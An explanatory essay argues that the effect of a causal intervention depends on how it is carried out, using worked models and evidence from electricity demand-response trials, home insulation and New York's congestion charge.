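# Why the Effect of an Intervention Depends on How It Is Carried Out

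## What do(X = x) says and what it leaves out

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as giving patients a drug or taxing a market. Its central concept is the intervention, in which somebody changes one variable and the researcher studies what happens to others. Interventions are often written as do(X = x), where X is the variable and x is its new value, a notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1990s. The notation leaves out the means, the concrete action that changes X, such as a price, a ban, a drug or an appeal. In many problems this omission does no harm. In others, two actions set X to the same value but have different effects on other variables, so a claim about "the effect of X" is incomplete unless it specifies how X was changed.

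Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine a trial that assigns some people to ride a bicycle thirty miles a week and others not to ride at all, then counts who loses five pounds or more. Unknown to the researchers, some of the rides are hilly and others flat. Some people would lose the weight only on the hills, where climbing is hard work, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster and use more energy. For people in either group, knowing that they ride thirty miles a week is not enough to determine whether they lose the weight, but it is all that the trial records about their riding.

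### Graphs and equations

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew such diagrams in the 1920s because algebraic equations don't show which variable is the cause. Suppose x is the severity of a disease, y the severity of a symptom, and u everything else that affects the symptom. The equation y = βx + u describes how the disease produces the symptom, but it can be rearranged into x = (y − u)/β, which could be misread to mean that the symptom produces the disease. An arrow from disease to symptom, with no arrow back, rules out that reading. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means that there is no direct effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect whose size must be estimated from data.

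A structural causal model is a causal graph with one equation per variable. Each equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The equals sign means that the right-hand side produces the left, and not the reverse.

The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into X, because X no longer responds to its former causes, and keeps the arrows out of X. This is why the operation is nicknamed "graph surgery". The distribution of an outcome Y after the intervention, P(y | do(x)), is defined as the distribution of Y in the altered model. It can differ a good deal from P(y | x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x.

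### A worked example

This example has three variables. Z is the result of a fair coin flip, recorded as 1 or 0. X equals Z with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Y = 2X + 3Z. The graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their running example. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they also do better at work whether they enrol or not. Let Z = 1 mean that a person is motivated, X = 1 that the person enrols, and Y the person's earnings. The table gives the share of people with each of the four combinations of Z and X, with no intervention and after each of two interventions.

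| Z | X | Y | No intervention | do(X = 1) | do(X = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 45% | 50% | 0% |

An observer who does not intervene will compare the people who enrolled (X = 1) with those who did not (X = 0). Of those who enrolled, nine in ten have Z = 1 and earn 5, and one in ten has Z = 0 and earns 2, so their average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. Of those who did not, one in ten has Z = 1 and earns 3, and the rest earn nothing, so their average is 0.3. The observed difference in average earnings is therefore 4.4.

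Under do(X = 1), the equation for X becomes the constant 1, and the coin Z still lands heads half the time. Half the people earn 5 and half earn 2, an average of 3.5. Under do(X = 0), half earn 3 and half earn nothing, an average of 1.5. The difference between these averages is 2, the coefficient of X in the equation for Y. The other 2.4 in the comparison of enrolled and unenrolled people comes from motivation. Motivation adds 3 units, and 90% of enrolled people are motivated compared with 10% of unenrolled people, so it contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

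A researcher who had recorded Z could find the effect of 2 without an experiment. Among motivated people, those who enrolled earn 5 and the others earn 3. Among unmotivated people, the figures are 2 and 0. The gap is 2 in both groups, so the population average is also 2. The formalism is attractive because it uses a graph and data on what people chose for themselves to predict what would happen if somebody else chose for them. The calculation doesn't require information about who would make that choice or how they would fill the places.

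### Why the means drops out

Suppose that two different actions both set X to x, and that do(X = x) describes each of them. To predict the result of either, the researcher replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the altered model for Y. The altered model is the same for both actions, so the predictions for Y and every other variable are the same, whatever the data. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) state in *Phenomenological Causality* that the framework implies that different ways of setting a variable to a given value have the same impact. In Pearl's example of a disease x and its symptom y, one more unit of x adds β units to y, whether the extra unit comes from inside or outside the system.

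This result depends on modularity, the assumption that one equation of a model can change while the others stay the same. Some writers call it autonomy or invariance. Applying the result to a real action also requires that the action directly affect only X. If both assumptions hold, the altered model correctly describes the world after the action, and it makes no difference how X was set. If either fails, the calculation is still correct for the model, but the model no longer describes the world the action produced.

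In the training example, suppose an agency enrols everyone by giving each person a place and changes nothing else. Average earnings are 3.5, as computed. Now suppose it orders everyone to attend, and the sessions clash with working hours, so each person loses half a unit of pay. X is still 1 for everybody, but average earnings are 3.0, and the gain over a world without the programme is 1.5 instead of 2. The lost half unit is a side effect, which is an effect of the method on the outcome that does not pass through the variable the action targets. Side effects can also raise the outcome. A campaign that filled every place by making everybody motivated would bring average earnings to 5, and most observers would credit the training with the gain that came from motivation.

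An order can also go wrong by changing the equation for Y itself. People who attend because they must may concentrate less, so that a place on the course is worth 1 unit to them instead of 2. Average earnings are then 2.5, even though nobody has lost working hours. Wang and colleagues warn of this possibility in medicine, where giving a treatment may change how the patient behaves or reports symptoms. The link from treatment to outcome in the records of people who chose the treatment is then a poor guide to what happens when a doctor imposes it.

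Many actions are soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. In the model, a soft intervention replaces the equation for X with a new equation, whereas do(X = x) replaces it with a constant. An advertisement for the training programme is a soft intervention because motivated people are still more likely to enrol. The way a soft intervention is carried out can matter even when it has no side effects and every other equation stays the same. Suppose one advertisement raises enrolment among unmotivated people from 10% to 20%, and another raises it among motivated people from 90% to 100%. Each raises total enrolment from 50% to 55%. If Y = 2X + 3Z, each adds 0.1 to average earnings. But if the course is worth 4 units to motivated people and 2 to the rest, the advertisement that reaches motivated people adds 0.2 and the other adds 0.1. The effect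 then depends on who the additional participants are, which can't be determined from the rise in total enrolment.

### Consistency and versions of treatment

Statisticians in medicine and the social sciences often work without graphs. For each person they imagine a set of potential outcomes: Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) the outcome without it. Only one of the two is ever observed. To connect potential outcomes to recorded data, statisticians need a condition called consistency, which holds that a person observed with X = x has the outcome they would have had if somebody had set X to x. Wang and colleagues show that consistency plays the same role for potential outcomes as modularity does for structural equations. Both let a researcher move from what people did to what would happen if someone intervened.

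Many texts treat the potential outcome Y(x) and the outcome under do(X = x) as the same thing. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, shows that equating them is a choice. In one example, two analysts study how a job applicant's gender affects the score an employer gives. Gender changes the score by β directly and by α through work experience. The first analyst applies do() to gender, which lets experience change too, and finds α + β. The second assumes that potential outcomes are independent of gender among people with equal experience, and finds β. Both analysts have the same data and consider a change in the applicant's gender, but they differ in what they allow to change with it.

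Consistency fails most easily when one label covers several versions of treatment, which are different ways of receiving what the records show as the same treatment, or as the same value of X. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) works through a case inspired by a trial in 31 Belarusian maternity hospitals, which offered some mothers a programme to encourage breastfeeding. The "treatment" could be the offer of the programme, taking part in it, starting to breastfeed, or breastfeeding for three full months. A health authority can decide only whether to offer the programme; the rest is up to the mother. Starting to breastfeed also covers several versions, because some mothers stop within weeks and others go on for months, some add formula, and some use a bottle. The comparison group can be mixed as well, because "did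 not breastfeed for three full months" covers everything from no breastfeeding to almost three months of it.

An estimate from such data averages over the mix of versions in the data. In the cycling example, suppose (with invented numbers) that riding on hills makes 40% of people lose five pounds, while riding on the flat makes 20% do so. A trial in which half the riders have hills will give an estimate of 30%. A trial in a flatter district, where one rider in ten has hills, will give 22%. Neither estimate is wrong, and they would differ even if the riders in the two places were alike.

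The phrase "no different versions" comes from the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which the statistician Donald Rubin named in 1980. His 1986 wording, which NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* reproduces, is broader than the phrase suggests. A unit's outcome under a treatment must be "the same no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment t", which rules out any effect of the means. SUTVA also requires that one person's treatment not affect other people's outcomes. This fails for vaccines, for instance, because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours.

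The textbook version of the requirement, in the chapter *Causality* of Imbens and Rubin (2015), is that "there are no different forms or versions of each treatment level" that lead to different potential outcomes. Their example is two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one so old that it has lost some of its strength. A person with a headache then has three possible treatments (no aspirin, the fresh tablet or the old one), but the records show only two. They add that how a drug is given can also count as a version, because a person who chooses to take it may then act differently from a person who had no choice.

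They also offer repairs. The researcher can split the label, so that strong and weak aspirin become separate treatments. The researcher can define the treatment as a tablet drawn at random from the available stock, which restores a definite answer, though only for that stock. Or the outcome can be cruder, dead or alive instead of a detailed measure of health, so that small differences between versions stop showing. Splitting looks like the honest course, but it has a price. Schwartz and colleagues hold that every study breaks the no-versions rule to some extent, and they point out that a narrower definition of the exposure makes the findings harder to carry over to anything else. A result about thirty miles a week on one particular hilly path is precise and of little use to people elsewhere. What the rule asks for is milder than uniformity in any case: versions may differ as much as they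 like, provided that the differences do not change anyone's outcome. (Whether consistency is an assumption at all is itself in dispute, since Pearl, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, argues that it is a theorem.)

### Which actions do(X = x) describes

A forecast based on do(X = x) applies only to an action that replaces the equation for X and leaves the other equations unchanged. If two ways of changing X have different effects, then at least one of them did not meet this condition, or the model's other equations were wrong. The difference does not refute the formalism, but applying it in practice requires working out which real actions do(X = x) describes.

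Pearl's own answer is that it describes an ideal. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, calls it a "minimally invasive intervention", one that sets X to x with certainty and has no side effects on the outcome. Such an action may not exist for a given variable. Pearl argues that the quantity is worth knowing all the same, and the argument is a good one within its limits. For an action I that works only through X, in a model where X and Y have no hidden common cause, the effect of the action follows from the effect of X:

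E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) · E[Y | do(x)]

The average result of an action is the average of the ideal results for each value of X, weighted by how often the action leads to that value. If a lottery gave a training place to three people in four regardless of motivation, average earnings would be 0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 3.0. The same table of ideal results works for any number of lotteries. It can also make it unnecessary to test policies one by one. If smoking had no effect on cancer, Pearl notes, neither a cigarette tax nor anti-smoking lessons in schools could lower cancer rates by reducing smoking.

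The same quantity can help detect side effects. It is the upper limit on the part of an action's effect that runs through X, so an action whose total effect exceeds it must also affect the outcome by another route. A smaller effect is harder to interpret. The action may have moved X only part of the way, or it may have moved X fully and also done some harm, like the compulsory sessions that lowered people's pay by half a unit. An effect exactly equal to the limit doesn't rule out side effects either, because a helpful one and a harmful one can cancel out.

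To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs to know what else the action affects. Neither the notation nor a measurement of X, however accurate, can show this. The researcher has to look at the details of the case, such as what the household did with its dirty dishes or where the drivers went. Janzing and Garrido Mejia start from a further difficulty. An action is an intervention on X alone if it changes other things only through X, and nobody can check that without already having some view of what causes what.

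## Household electricity: the same saving now, different use later

A power grid must match supply to demand at every moment, so utilities often want households to use less electricity during a few busy hours. They can ask people to cut back, pay them to, or switch appliances off remotely. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that the method can matter even for a variable as simple as a meter reading, using a small example in which someone persuades a resident not to start the dishwasher at a certain hour. Electricity use falls in that hour, but later use depends on whether the resident washes the dishes by hand or runs the machine later.

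### Three ways to leave the dishwasher off

Suppose the dishwasher would use 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) at 19:00, and everything else in the home uses 0.5 kWh in each hour of the evening. The resident agrees to leave the dishwasher off at 19:00. They could run it at 23:00 instead, or wash the dishes by hand at 20:00, when an electric heater would use 0.6 kWh to warm the water. If the dishwasher was half empty, they could add the dishes to the next day's load, which they would have run anyway, and so do one wash fewer. The table shows the household's use in kWh, with invented figures.

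| Action | 19:00 | 20:00 | 21:00 | 22:00 | 23:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine as usual | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Delay it to 23:00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Wash by hand at 20:00 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Drop the wash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the washing machine off, the electricity reading at 19:00 is the same whether the household delays the wash, does it by hand or skips it. Over the whole evening, delaying the wash saves nothing, washing by hand saves 0.4 kWh and skipping the wash saves 1 kWh.

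To write this as a model, let Xₜ be the household's use in hour t, and Bₜ the use of everything except dishwashing. M is 1 if the machine runs at 19:00 and 0 if it does not. Pₜ is the electricity that dishwashing postponed from 19:00 uses in a later hour t. Then:

X₁₉ = B₁₉ + M

Xₜ = Bₜ + Pₜ, for t = 20, 21, 22 and 23

P is a hidden variable because the meter records only totals. All three actions set M to 0, but they set P differently. Delaying the machine sets P₂₃ to 1, washing by hand sets P₂₀ to 0.6, and dropping the wash leaves P at 0 in every hour.

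On an ordinary evening P is 0 throughout, so under do(X₁₉ = 0.5) the model predicts that the household will use 0.5 kWh in every later hour. That is correct if the resident skips the wash and wrong otherwise. X₁₉ does not appear in the equations for later use, because electricity used at 19:00 does not affect electricity used at 23:00. But delaying the machine has the side effect of raising later use, because the dishes still need to be washed.

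No equation that computes later use from X₁₉ alone can fit all three actions, since X₁₉ has the same value in each. For example, a different modeller who assumes that people usually make up later for what they do not use now might write X₂₃ = B₂₃ + (1.5 − X₁₉). With this equation, do(X₁₉ = 0.5) gives 1.5 kWh at 23:00, which is correct for the delayed machine and wrong for the other two actions.

### Savings that come back within hours

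Hourly meter readings can show how often households postpone their electricity use and how often they do without. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, compared three ways of cutting peak use in a 17-month trial with a Canadian utility. They asked 603 households to use less electricity for three hours in the morning or evening, about three or four times a month. Each household had its own random schedule, so on any given day some received a request and others did not. A household could earn up to 6 Canadian dollars for a large cut. Another 365 households received no requests, as a comparison.

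One group had to make its cuts by hand. In a second group, electricians installed remote switches on water heaters, electric heating or car chargers, which households could operate from a phone app. The third group had the same switches, but the utility operated them unless the household opted out. The third group cut its use by 26.3% during the requests, compared with 4.8% for the app group and 5.3% for the manual group, so the switches made no measurable difference when people had to operate them themselves. Doubling the reward for the largest cuts also made no measurable difference.

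In the two hours after a request ended, the automatic group used about 23% more electricity than it otherwise would have, as water tanks and rooms warmed up again and cars resumed charging. If the group's normal use is about the same in all five hours, this extra use offset nearly three-fifths of the saving. The other two groups showed no such increase. After morning requests, the manual group still used about 4% less than it otherwise would have, perhaps because people left appliances off for the rest of the morning.

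How the cut was made affected the rebound, beyond the effect of the cut's size. The automatic group made a much larger cut and had a larger rebound. If the other two groups had rebounded in proportion to their smaller cuts, they would have used 4 to 5% more electricity in the two hours after a request. Their use changed by less than half a per cent, with a margin of error of a little over two percentage points.

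A likely reason is that the two groups turned off different things. A water tank that has cooled must heat up again, and an electric car must still be charged by morning. People acting by hand may have chosen things they could do without, such as lights. They may also have put off tasks for longer than two hours, and a load of laundry moved to the weekend would not show up in this comparison. The rebound is a problem for the utility because many homes switching back on at once can cause a new peak. Bailey and colleagues suggest ending the cuts at different times in different homes.

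Automation can also move electricity use to earlier hours. In an experiment with Ecobee smart thermostats, researchers encouraged 2,133 randomly chosen customers to turn on a feature that responds to time-of-day prices. According to *Savings versus Comfort*, the researchers' summary in *Resources*, the thermostats then cooled homes in the early morning, when electricity was cheapest. In the full paper, Blonz et al. (2025) add that customers seldom overrode the feature when uncomfortable.

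*The future of heat*, by the charity Nesta, describes a similar trial with heat pumps in 58 British homes between January and April 2025. Nesta and the energy supplier OVO raised the thermostat settings by 1°C before the evening peak, then lowered them to 1°C below the usual level from 4 to 7 pm on weekdays. This moved about 30% of heating demand out of the peak, and many residents did not notice.

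Preheating is also a problem for a causal graph of hourly use, in which arrows run forward in time. The plan to cut use at 17:00 causes both the higher use at 15:00 and the lower use at 17:00, since the later drop cannot cause the earlier rise. An unexpected cut of the same size, such as a brief power failure, would leave use in the earlier hours unchanged.

All these shifts happen within about a day of the cut. Bailey and colleagues found that none of their groups changed their use during the same hours on days without a request. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024) similarly reports that in a thermostat trial by the Ontario utility Hydro One, use on other days and after the season closely resembled the earlier pattern in most regions.

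### Appeals and prices in Kyoto

A cut can also lower later use if people get used to using less. In the equations above, this habit would be a second hidden variable, which reduces the everyday use B for weeks or months. In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) tested whether appeals and high prices create such habits.

The researchers wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in the Keihanna area of Kyoto prefecture, and 691 eligible households took part. Each participating household received a smart meter, a display and 24,000 yen (about $240). They randomly assigned 153 households to a control group, 154 to a group that received appeals and 384 to a group that faced high peak prices. The experiment covered 15 hot weekdays in the summer of 2012 and 21 cold ones the following winter. On the afternoon before each of these days, both treated groups received a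 text message announcing a three-hour peak. Both messages included a request to reduce electricity use, and the price group's message also gave the peak price, which was 65, 85 or 105 US cents per kWh instead of the usual 25 or so.

The table shows how far each group's use fell below that of the control group. A negative figure means that the group used more.

| Period | Appeals | Prices |
|---|---|---|
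| Peak hours, first three summer days | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Peak hours, last three summer days | 0.3% | 11.9% |
| Peak hours, first three winter days | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| Peak hours, last three winter days | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| Three hours before and after the summer peak | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Peak hours, three months after the summer experiment | −1.7% | 8.1% |
| Peak hours, three months after the winter experiment | −0.8% | 8.5% |

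Only the two 8% figures for appeals are statistically distinguishable from zero. The appeals lost most of their effect after the first three days, regained it after a break of about three months, and then lost it again. Psychologists call this loss of effect habituation. Prices kept reducing peak use, by a summer average of 14% at the lowest price and 17% at the highest. The cut was smaller at the end of the summer, possibly because those days fell in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning and so have less to cut.

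Neither group moved its use into neighbouring hours. The price group used less in those hours too, whereas delaying chores such as running the dishwasher would have increased its use. It also kept using about 8% less in peak hours for three months after the high prices ended, while the appeals group returned to the control group's level.

Ito and colleagues used a follow-up survey to look for the reason. New appliances do not explain the difference, because both treated groups bought more energy-efficient air conditioners than the control group, by similar margins (8 and 9 percentage points). Habits are a better candidate, because households in the price group were 8 to 15 points more likely than the control group to say they used their heaters, computers, washing machines and other appliances efficiently. The appeals group showed no clear change. People who have just paid high prices for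 electricity may overstate how careful they are, but the meters also recorded lower use in the price group, which makes its reports easier to believe.

The experiment is seriously limited as a test of whether the means matters, because the appeals cut peak use by an average of 3.1% over the summer, while the prices cut it by 15.4%. Perhaps any cut leaves a habit in proportion to its size, however the household made it. If so, the appeals group should have used about 1.6% less after the summer. Its measured use was 1.7% higher, but the margin of error was nearly six points, so the data are compatible with a lasting saving of 1.6%. The size of the cut could therefore explain the difference in later use here, although the same kind of check ruled out that explanation in the Canadian trial.

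A cleaner test would include a group whose peak price was only slightly above normal, so that it saved as much electricity as the appeals group. This group would also have to be told the price without being asked to save electricity, since the price group in Kyoto received both a higher price and an appeal. Any later difference between the two groups would then come from whether a price or an appeal produced the saving.

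The households had also volunteered, and may have been more interested in saving electricity than their neighbours. Ito and colleagues compared them with a random sample from the area and found similar incomes and electricity use, but could not compare motivation. A difference in motivation would affect how far the percentages apply elsewhere, but would not bias the comparison between the groups, because the researchers chose at random which message each household received.

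### Nine months of rationing in Brazil

Brazil provides evidence over a much longer period. In 2000, hydropower generated 94% of the country's electricity, and a lack of rain in early 2001 left the reservoirs in several regions very low. To avoid blackouts, the government ran an energy-saving programme in those regions from June 2001 to February 2002. The South, where rain had been plentiful, was exempt. Costa and Gerard (2018), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, use the South as a comparison to estimate the programme's effect on the Southeast and Midwest. ("Hysteresis" means that an effect outlasts its cause.)

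The programme combined several means:

- **Quotas:** most households had to keep to 80% of their use between May and July of the previous year.
- **Fines:** households that exceeded their quota paid a surcharge of 50% on use above 200 kWh a month, and 200% on use above 500 kWh.
- **Power cuts:** households that repeatedly exceeded their quota risked losing power for three to six days, though the utilities lacked the staff to carry out many of these cuts.
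- **Bonuses:** some households that stayed below their quota received money back.
- **Appeals:** television reports compared the savings with the target every day, and the campaign appealed to patriotism.

Electricity use per household fell by 23%. After the programme ended, use partly recovered and then settled at about 12% below the level it would otherwise have reached. It stayed there until at least 2014, when the data end, so about half the saving had lasted 12 years. In surveys, households mostly reported changed habits.

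Comparing regions cannot show which part of the programme produced the lasting change, but Costa and Gerard could isolate the effect of the quotas by studying people who had recently moved home. The utility based these people's quotas on their first three months of bills. Electricity use varies with the seasons, so similar households received different quotas depending on when they had moved. Lower quotas led to lower use, and between 36% and 56% of that effect lasted. The appeals reached all these households alike, so differences in exposure to them are unlikely to explain this result.

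The appeals probably still mattered during the crisis. Gerard (2013), in *What Changes Energy Consumption, and for How Long?*, calculated that financial incentives alone could explain the savings only if households had been five times as sensitive to price as in normal times. Appeals on their own soon lost their effect in Kyoto, but in Brazil they came with fines and a visible emergency, and may have made people respond more strongly to both. If so, the effect of an appeal can depend on what accompanies it, and adding up the separate effects of quotas, fines and appeals would not give the effect of the whole programme.

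In both countries, about half of the original saving outlasted the policy. Peak prices in Kyoto cut use by about 15%, and 8 percentage points of that cut remained after the policy ended. The Brazilian programme cut use by 23%, and 12 points remained. This fits the idea that lasting savings depend more on the size of the first cut than on how it was achieved. But two cases are weak support, and the follow-up lasted three months in one and 12 years in the other.

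How much lasting savings are worth depends partly on why they last. Costa and Gerard distinguish between a household that has changed its habits and no longer wants to use more electricity, and one that wants to use more but still feels social pressure to save. Both may use the same amount, but the second is going without electricity it wants, which the meter does not show. People who expect a policy to last may also buy equipment that they would not buy for a nine-month emergency.

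### Insulating a cold home

Some households keep their homes colder than they would like because they cannot afford more heating. An efficiency upgrade makes heating cheaper, and they may use the saving to turn it up. Like the dirty dishes, the unmet need for warmth is a hidden variable that affects later use.

D'Amico, Pomponi and colleagues (2025), in *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?*, study this with a causal graph of English homes. Wall insulation affects gas use along two paths. On the physical path, the home loses less heat, so it needs less gas. On the behavioural path, bills take up a smaller share of income, so the household can afford to heat more. They estimate that insulating the walls of every home, compared with insulating none, would reduce gas use for heating by about 2,980 kWh a year per home, or 19%. Households with low energy costs relative to their income would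 save a good deal, while those that spend more than 10% of their income on energy would save little or nothing.

Engineers' forecasts for such homes can be wrong before any work begins, because engineers assume that people heat their homes to a normal temperature and so overestimate how much gas a poor household uses. Researchers call this the prebound effect. The better-known rebound effect is the shortfall between the forecast saving and the actual one. D'Amico and colleagues argue that the extra heating is not wasteful, because cold and damp homes contribute to respiratory and heart disease. A programme that saves no gas in these homes may still improve health.

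Higher prices also cut gas use, but they do it by making people heat their homes less. D'Amico and colleagues cite official figures from late 2022, when 63% of British adults said they were using less gas and electricity because of the cost of living. Almost all of them were heating their homes less often. If insulation and a price rise reduce a home's gas use by the same amount, the insulated home stays as warm as before, while the other gets colder. An estimate of how gas use affects health would therefore be of little use unless we knew whether insulation or higher prices had caused the reduction.

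The finding about poorer households is less certain than the average. D'Amico and colleagues used survey data from 2015 to 2018, not a trial, and based the arrows in their graph on theory and earlier research. The survey's gas costs come from a computer model that assumes people heat their living rooms to 21°C and other rooms to 18°C. The finding concerns households that cannot afford this much heating and so spend less than the model assumes. The researchers treat this as selection bias and show that their method can correct for it if their graph is right. They could not check the result against gas meter readings from the same homes.

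## Road traffic: fewer cars here, and where the others go

Cars can move to another road, just as electricity use can move to another hour. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's second example is a road whose traffic can be reduced in two ways. A strict speed limit makes the road less attractive, so drivers may take a different route and add to the traffic there. Better public transport would not have this effect, because people who switch to a bus or train no longer make the trip by car.

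### Two roads and a bus line

Suppose that 2,000 people an hour drive from a suburb to a town centre, one to a car. They can take a north road, which is 10 km long, or a south road, which is 12 km long. Both roads get slower as they fill up. If N cars an hour use the north road and S use the south road, the trips take:

Minutes on the north road = 10 + N/100 + t

Minutes on the south road = 14 + S/100

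Here t is the delay that a lower speed limit adds on the north road, and it starts at zero. Drivers prefer the faster road, so they switch until both trips take equally long. This happens when 1,200 cars take the north road and 800 take the south road, and each trip then takes 22 minutes.

The town wants 200 fewer cars an hour on the north road. A speed limit that adds 4 minutes to the drive achieves this because 200 drivers an hour switch to the south road. More buses can also achieve it, but they have to attract 400 drivers an hour. If only 200 people gave up driving on the north road, it would become faster than the south road, and some drivers would switch to it from the south road.

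The table shows the results per hour, with invented figures. It assumes that a car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and that the extra buses emit 80 kg in total.

| | North road | South road | Minutes per trip | Total driving | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,200 cars | 800 cars | 22 | 21,600 km | 3,240 kg |
| Speed limit | 1,000 cars | 1,000 cars | 24 | 22,000 km | 3,300 kg |
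| More buses | 1,000 cars | 600 cars | 20 | 17,200 km | 2,660 kg |

Traffic on the north road is the same after either action, but the speed limit adds 200 cars to the south road, while the buses remove 200 from it. The speed limit slightly increases total driving because the south road is longer, and the buses reduce it by a fifth.

To see which arrows each action uses, let D be the total number of drivers. Setting the two trip times equal gives:

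N = (D + 400 − 100t)/2

S = (D − 400 + 100t)/2

In the causal graph, D and t each have an arrow to N and an arrow to S. The speed limit affects N and S through t, and the buses affect them through D. There is no arrow between N and S, so do(N = 1,000) leaves the south road at 800 cars, which is wrong for both actions. As with the household's meter readings, no equation that computes S from N alone can fit both actions. For example, S = 2,000 − N is correct for the speed limit but wrong for the buses.

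Displacement can also mislead researchers who measure the effect. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a place that had a policy with the change in a similar place that did not. Suppose a researcher uses the south road as the comparison. After the speed limit, the north road has lost 200 cars and the south road has gained 200, so the estimated effect is a fall of 400, twice the true figure. After the buses, both roads have lost 200 cars, so the researcher finds no effect.

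A toll can divert traffic or reduce it. If the town charges drivers only on the north road, some will move to the south road, as with the speed limit. If it charges them on both roads, some will take the bus or stay at home, and both roads will lose traffic.

### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, New York City has charged vehicles for entering Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The charge is $9 a day for most cars that enter in the daytime. Two highways along the edges of the island, the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway, are free. Drivers who used to pass through the zone can therefore avoid the charge by going around it, but drivers whose destination is inside the zone cannot. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of economists taken before the charge began. Nine in ten expected it to reduce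 congestion substantially inside the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic would increase just outside.

The official evaluation, MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), covers the zone and some of the roads around it. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs the city's public transport and collects the charge. From January to October 2025, about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone and the two free highways than in a baseline built from 2022 and 2023 counts. Driving inside the zone fell by an estimated 7.1% from the year before. Subway trips into the zone rose by 9%, but they were already rising before the charge, so this figure does not show how many drivers switched to the subway.

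Planners had feared that traffic would move to highways outside the zone. The MTA compared weekday traffic there in spring 2024 and spring 2025:

| Highway | Change in traffic |
|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway | −7.4% |
| Major Deegan Expressway | −7.1% |
| Brooklyn-Queens Expressway | −5.0% |
| Van Wyck Expressway | −0.2% |
| Trans-Manhattan Expressway | +1.2% |
| FDR Drive, three locations | +0.9% to +3.2% |

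The FDR Drive is a free route past the zone, so we would expect a small increase there if some drivers were making a detour. But most of these figures come from counts lasting about 50 hours, and traffic varies a good deal between counts. The MTA also reports that rush-hour traffic on the FDR Drive rose by up to 12% between October 2024 and March 2025, though much of this may be seasonal. At Jackson Street, one of the three locations, daily traffic in April 2025 was 4.9% higher than in October 2024 but only 0.9% higher than in April 2024.

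Some displacement was very local. The MTA calculated that the average delay at East 36th Street and Second Avenue, inside the zone, had grown by 22 seconds in the morning peak and 29 seconds at midday. The city changed the timing of the traffic lights.

Comparing one year with the next cannot separate the effect of the charge from the effects of other changes, so Cook and colleagues compared New York with a weighted mix of five other cities (Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore). Using distant cities also avoids the problem with the south road, because New York drivers trying to escape the charge will not divert to them. They used Google Maps data on speeds throughout the metropolitan area, and sorted roads outside the zone by how many of their cars had been heading for it before the charge.

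In the first two months, speeds rose by 16% on roads where at least 80% of the cars had been heading for the zone, and by 4% where fewer than 20% had been. If drivers had mainly responded by taking detours, many of the roads with little zone-bound traffic should have become slower. In the Bronx, however, speeds fell by 2.5%. This seems to conflict with the MTA's lower traffic counts on two Bronx highways, but the MTA counted cars at single points in spring, while Cook and colleagues measured speeds across the borough in January and February.

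The latest version of the study, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), reports an 11% rise in speeds inside the zone, compared with 15% in the first version. Both versions find that speeds also rose outside it. Gizmodo's *Turns out congestion pricing has been good for drivers in the suburbs*, which describes an earlier draft, reports that drivers who stayed out of the zone saved about eight seconds per trip, or 461,000 hours a week in total.

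Speeds cannot be converted directly into numbers of cars. Removing a tenth of the cars hardly changes the speed on a nearly empty road but can raise it a lot on a road close to jamming. Car density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, both entrances to the zone, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge. Faster traffic outside the zone is good evidence against large-scale displacement, but it does not show how many drivers gave up their trips, took the train or found another route.

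Studies that use nearby streets for comparison have to check whether traffic has moved onto those streets. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares the two sides of the 60th Street boundary, using records of about 1.6 million ambulance call-outs. Passenger traffic fell by roughly 21% near the boundary, ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, and there was little evidence that traffic had moved to adjacent areas.

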